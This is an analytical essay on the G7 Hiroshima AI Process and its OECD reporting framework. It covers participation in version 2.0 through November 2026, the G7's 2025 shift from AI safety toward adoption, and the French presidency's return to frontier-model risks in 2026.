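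Participants object much more strongly to scores. When Ema and colleagues showed them a sample ranking in June 2025, some protested, and the OECD has since reported their argument that rankings could "penalise honesty and deter participation". Ema and colleagues accept that someone should verify the information, but suggest that audits might work better outside the scheme.

The OECD and participants also say that preparing a report helped companies internally, by clarifying who was responsible for what and getting technical, legal and executive staff to talk to one another. This is plausible, and would be useful even if few outsiders read the reports, but the evidence is the participants' own account. Industry also sees an advantage in a common format. In the OECD (2025) announcement of the analysis, Amanda Craig of Microsoft argued that the framework could streamline reporting as expectations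 about transparency take shape. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) also supports a common format, provided that reporting stays at each organisation's discretion.

Most of what Bogen and colleagues recommend does not require ranking companies, though the worry about rankings is reasonable because a crude score could easily reward confident prose over candour. They want companies to answer in the form itself, even if that means copying text from elsewhere, and to distinguish existing practices from planned ones. They also want companies to disclose whether an outsider audited any part of the report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. A company could do all this without revealing a trade secret, and readers would know which claims no outsider had checked.

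### Version 2.0 and who reports now

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The main change is that the questions now depend on an organisation's role, so model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) can each concentrate on the most relevant ones. In 2025, several organisations wrote "not applicable" under questions that did not fit their business.

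The OECD simplified the form, particularly for SMEs, and updated it to cover AI agents. Respondents can now refer to tools in the OECD's catalogue of methods for trustworthy AI instead of describing them from scratch. These changes should mean much less writing for small firms that only use AI, though it is less clear that they reduce the work for large model developers.

Version 2.0 deals with the confusion about roles, but the OECD still does not review or verify what organisations submit. The organisations remain solely responsible for the accuracy of their submissions.

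By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*. By the end of November, the OECD listed 60 reports from 44 organisations, 19 of which reported for the first time in 2026. Ten of these newcomers are French, including RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. No French organisation had reported in 2025, so France's G7 presidency probably helped. No organisation has yet reported from the United Kingdom or from Italy, whose presidency oversaw the framework's design.

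Most of the growth has come from the smaller firms and deployers that version 2.0 was meant to attract. Coverage of the leading model developers has changed little:

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Amazon | Yes | No, though it pledged to in May |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
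| Mistral AI | No | No, though it pledged to in May |
| Meta, xAI | No | No |

No Chinese developer is on the list either.

Pledges have become a weaker guide to whether companies will report. All 13 companies that pledged in February 2025 reported that year, but of the more than 50 organisations that pledged to use version 2.0, only about 20 had published a new report by the end of November 2026. Nine of the 25 first-round organisations, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, also had no 2026 report on the OECD's public list, although more than a year had passed since their last one. The OECD could remove them from the brand page for that, but their old reports were still on the list.

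Readers can now check whether organisations that have reported twice changed their answers. The OECD plans another analysis, based on reports it received by 1 September 2026.

The scheme's only penalty is losing a place under the brand, which cannot affect a developer that has never reported. Meta and Mistral AI were among the 17 organisations that helped to design the framework, fewer than half of which had reported by late 2025. The main pressure left is bad publicity, which is probably weak. Even in Bogen and colleagues' survey of 110 people from the AI community, about half knew of the framework but not in any detail.

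The OECD has responded mostly by making the form easier and promoting it more widely. That helps with small firms, but the length of the questionnaire is unlikely to be the reason Meta did not report. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments in the Friends Group and large corporate customers count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems, choose partners or award funding. A developer that did not report could then lose business, even though reporting would remain voluntary.

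## Canada's presidency in 2025, the change in US policy, and what followed in 2026

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, three weeks into Canada's presidency. That day he revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 published the Hiroshima code. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 23 January. It made "global AI dominance" US policy, to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials had to review what the government had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

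The new administration explained its position to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to Kirton, 62 countries, the EU and the African Union accepted it. The 62 included the other five G7 countries.

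The British government gave its own reasons, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US government dropped "safety" from its institute's name on 3 June, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The G7 leaders met in Canada less than two weeks later.

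### The Kananaskis statement

The leaders met in Kananaskis, Alberta, from 15 to 17 June. Canada did not seek a joint communiqué, reportedly to avoid a public dispute with the United States. The G7 *Chair's Summary* (2025) records that the leaders instead agreed to six joint statements, on subjects that included wildfires, migrant smuggling and AI. All the members had to accept these statements, as they would a communiqué, but the statements had much less room for unfinished items, each of which would usually get a paragraph in a communiqué.

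The AI statement was the longest text of the summit, at about 1,800 words. In this G7 (2025) *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity*, the leaders concentrated on adoption, which means getting more organisations to use AI. They made promises in four areas:

- Governments would use more AI in public services. Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" with a series of "Rapid Solution Labs", and a new G7 AI Network would put together a catalogue of AI tools that members could share.
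- SMEs would get help under an AI Adoption Roadmap, which the leaders attached as an annex. They promised continued investment in adoption programmes, including access to computing power, a "blueprint" based on firms' experience, exchanges of skilled people, and tools to increase trust in AI.
- On energy, the leaders accepted that AI would put growing pressure on electricity grids, and asked ministers for a work plan by the end of the year. Energy ministers produced one in Toronto at the end of October.
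- Developing countries would get better access to AI, mostly through initiatives that already existed, such as Italy's AI Hub.

The leaders mentioned the Hiroshima process twice in the statement and three times in the annex, mainly in three contexts. They said they would develop tools to raise confidence in AI, "including by leveraging the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process". They listed the "Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group" among the channels for working with developing countries. They also promised to "[r]aise awareness of the HAIP Code of Conduct Reporting Framework", which the OECD had opened four months earlier.

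Only the last of these directly concerns how developers of advanced AI behave, and it commits the G7 to publicity. The leaders did not call on more companies to follow the code or report on it, nor did they mention the brand they had promised in Apulia.

The annex also changed the audience for the Hiroshima work. The leaders wanted to "translate shared principles into concrete tools for SMEs", many of which use AI systems that others built. A small firm that buys a chatbot for its customers cannot protect the model's weights or test whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, so it cannot carry out much of the code of conduct. The process could give the firm some reassurance for its customers, which seems to be mainly what the leaders meant by trust.

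### The wording of Apulia and Kananaskis

A comparison with the leaders' AI commitments of June 2024 shows how much else had changed:

| Subject | Apulia, 2024 | Kananaskis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI that members want | "human-centric, safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", with a "human-centric approach" |
| Risk | "a risk-based approach" to governance | AI that "mitigates negative externalities" |
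| National security | Not an aim of the AI commitments | AI that "promotes our national security" |
| National AI institutes | "deepening coordination" on risk management and standards | No mention |
| Differences between national rules | More "interoperability" | No mention |
| Reporting on the code | A brand for organisations that take part | Raising awareness |

At Kananaskis, the G7 still used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" only when naming a 2024 action plan on AI at work. "Secure" usually refers to protection against attackers and misuse. "Safe" also covers unintended harm, such as when a medical system gives bad advice or a model acts against its developer's wishes. "Responsible" could cover those cases too, but it is vaguer and describes people better than machines.

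The statement uses the word "risks" only once, where the leaders refer to developing countries' fear of "disruption and exclusion" from the AI revolution. "Negative externalities" is an economist's term for harm to people outside a transaction. The term could cover cyberattacks as well as pollution, but half the times the leaders use it, they are discussing energy.

The leaders' silence on AI institutes may matter less than it seems, because most G7 countries' institutes had belonged to an international network since November 2024 and could cooperate without instructions from the leaders. The leaders also kept some of the older language on rights, promising to respect human rights and privacy when governments use AI, and personal data and intellectual property when SMEs use it.

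By Kirton's count, 8 of the 47 AI commitments at Kananaskis (17%) recognised risks, compared with 21 of 24 (88%) at Charlevoix, the summit Canada hosted in 2018. He describes the move from risks to rewards as deliberate.

Kirton is surely right that there was a drop, but its size is doubtful. He marks the eight commitments from 2025 that he counted as dealing with risk, but not the 21 from 2018. Seven of the 24 commitments made at Charlevoix in 2018 were about training workers or involving women and other under-represented groups in AI. Since he excluded only three of the 24, he must have counted at least four of those seven as dealing with risk. He did not count a similar promise made at Kananaskis in 2025, to encourage girls to study science and technology.

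The eight also include two nearly identical sentences, one from the statement and one from the annex, but omit the promise to publicise the Reporting Framework, which is about how developers manage risk.

Counting also gives every commitment the same weight. "We will power AI now and into the future" counts as one, and so does the order for an energy work plan with a deadline. If the leaders had promised to have independent experts audit the largest developers, that would also have counted as one, though it would have mattered more than most of the other 47. Kirton's figures are also of limited help in comparing Italy's year with Canada's, because he gives no count of risk commitments for Apulia.

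### The Montréal declaration

The industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal in December to finish the year's work. In their G7 (2025) declaration of 9 December, they reported that Canada had launched the SME AI Adoption Blueprint, a collection of practical uses of AI in different industries, meant to help both governments and firms. In a separate G7 (2025) statement on the blueprint, the ministers set out actions for businesses, business associations and policymakers. They had also published the promised toolkit, a guide to deploying AI responsibly, aimed mainly at SMEs.

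The ministers presented the toolkit as building on the Hiroshima process. It shares the process's general aim, but it is guidance for firms that use AI and does not help establish whether the developers of the underlying models follow the code.

The term "risk-based" also returned. The ministers recognised a need to increase trust in AI, "such as through sector-specific and risk-based approaches", including in how developers build it. This was weaker than the Apulia text, in which the leaders said they would take a risk-based approach themselves, but it suggests that the G7 could still agree to the word "risk".

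The ministers were more positive about the Reporting Framework than the leaders had been in June. They credited it with "reinforcing accountability" and noted "the interest in its continued uptake". They also encouraged the OECD to provide guidance to help people "easily understand the published reports".

This request was sensible because companies had answered the same questions very differently. A guide could explain what red-teaming is, or what a good answer about model weights would contain, but it could not supply information a company had left out, such as a safeguard's error rate. The ministers did not ask the OECD to check the answers or press companies for more detail.

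### How far US policy explains the change

The timing and wording of the G7's shift fit well with the explanation that US policy caused it. Within five months of Trump's two orders, the G7 had moved from managing AI's risks to spreading its use. The leaders dropped the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which appeared in the Hiroshima code and in the title of the order that Trump had revoked. They added national security, which was one of the declared aims of Trump's replacement order.

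In February, five of the seven G7 countries signed the Paris summit statement, which called for AI that was, among other things, "safe, secure and trustworthy". Four months later, all seven agreed on a text at Kananaskis that did not include the word "safe" in its description of the AI they wanted. Because the G7 works by consensus, an American objection would have been enough to remove the word.

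This is an inference, however, because the negotiating drafts are not public and outsiders cannot tell who proposed which words. The United Kingdom had also refused to sign in Paris and had asked for more on national security, so it could have favoured "secure" over "safe" without pressure from Washington.

The change in US policy explains the choice of subject less well. Trump was also president in 2018, when the G7 agreed at Charlevoix on an AI text with much more about risk, including commitments on safety, bias and potential misuse. He withdrew his endorsement of that summit's communiqué on his way home, but over trade. His presence evidently did not rule out a text about risk. The comparison is limited, however, because in 2018 his administration had no order on AI dominance and the AI industry was much smaller.

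The G7 had also addressed AI adoption before Canada's 2025 presidency. At Charlevoix, the leaders promised to promote the use of AI by SMEs. While Biden was president, Italy's ministers endorsed a report on the subject in March 2024, and the leaders in Apulia committed to more cooperation on it. At Kananaskis, the leaders named the Italian report as a basis for their roadmap.

Several other governments were changing course at home. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the governor general suspended parliament after Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. His successor, Mark Carney, appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, in May. Shortly before the summit, Solomon said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. On 13 January, a week before Trump took office, the British government published a plan to spread AI through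 the economy.

In February, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment and said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Some of this was probably a response to competition from American companies rather than pressure from the US government. Kirton also mentions the delay to the EU's AI Act, but the Commission did not propose the delay until 19 November 2025, too late to have influenced the Kananaskis summit.

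Canada would probably have made AI adoption its main subject under almost any US president, and the Trump administration's views probably limited what the leaders could say about safety and common rules. Canada may also have chosen adoption partly because it expected Washington to agree to it. In that case, US influence began before drafting did and is difficult to separate from Canada's own priorities.

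The change in US policy does even less to explain why the monitoring is weak. The G7 members, including the US under Biden, agreed in 2024 on self-reporting without audits. The OECD opened the reporting framework two weeks after Trump's second order, and all the American companies that had pledged to report did so. His administration did not stop the scheme, though it would probably have resisted any attempt to make it stricter.

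### Evian and the return of frontier AI

Under France's presidency in 2026, the G7 paid more attention to the dangers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. In their declaration of 29 May (G7, 2026), the digital ministers warned that malicious actors could misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also commended the revised Reporting Framework.

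The leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. On 12 June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models on national security grounds. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how the order made the other members more worried about depending on American AI.

None of the nine statements the leaders adopted was mainly about AI. In one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, and asked cyber experts to share more information about frontier models. They did not mention the Hiroshima process in that paragraph. France's president, Macron (2026), also did not mention it when he told reporters about plans for a group of democracies to set common standards for frontier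 models.

When the digital ministers met online on 20 October, France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes it from the Japanese government's provisional translation. The statement covers misuse, loss of control, and measures that developers could take before and after release. The ministers built on the Hiroshima process and their May declaration, and they thought the Reporting Framework was useful, along with other existing work. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, but did not decide to create one.

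A stricter promise followed outside the G7 on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) cited the Hiroshima process and committed its signatories to safety standards overseen by national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed that day, but Canada and France were the only G7 governments to do so.
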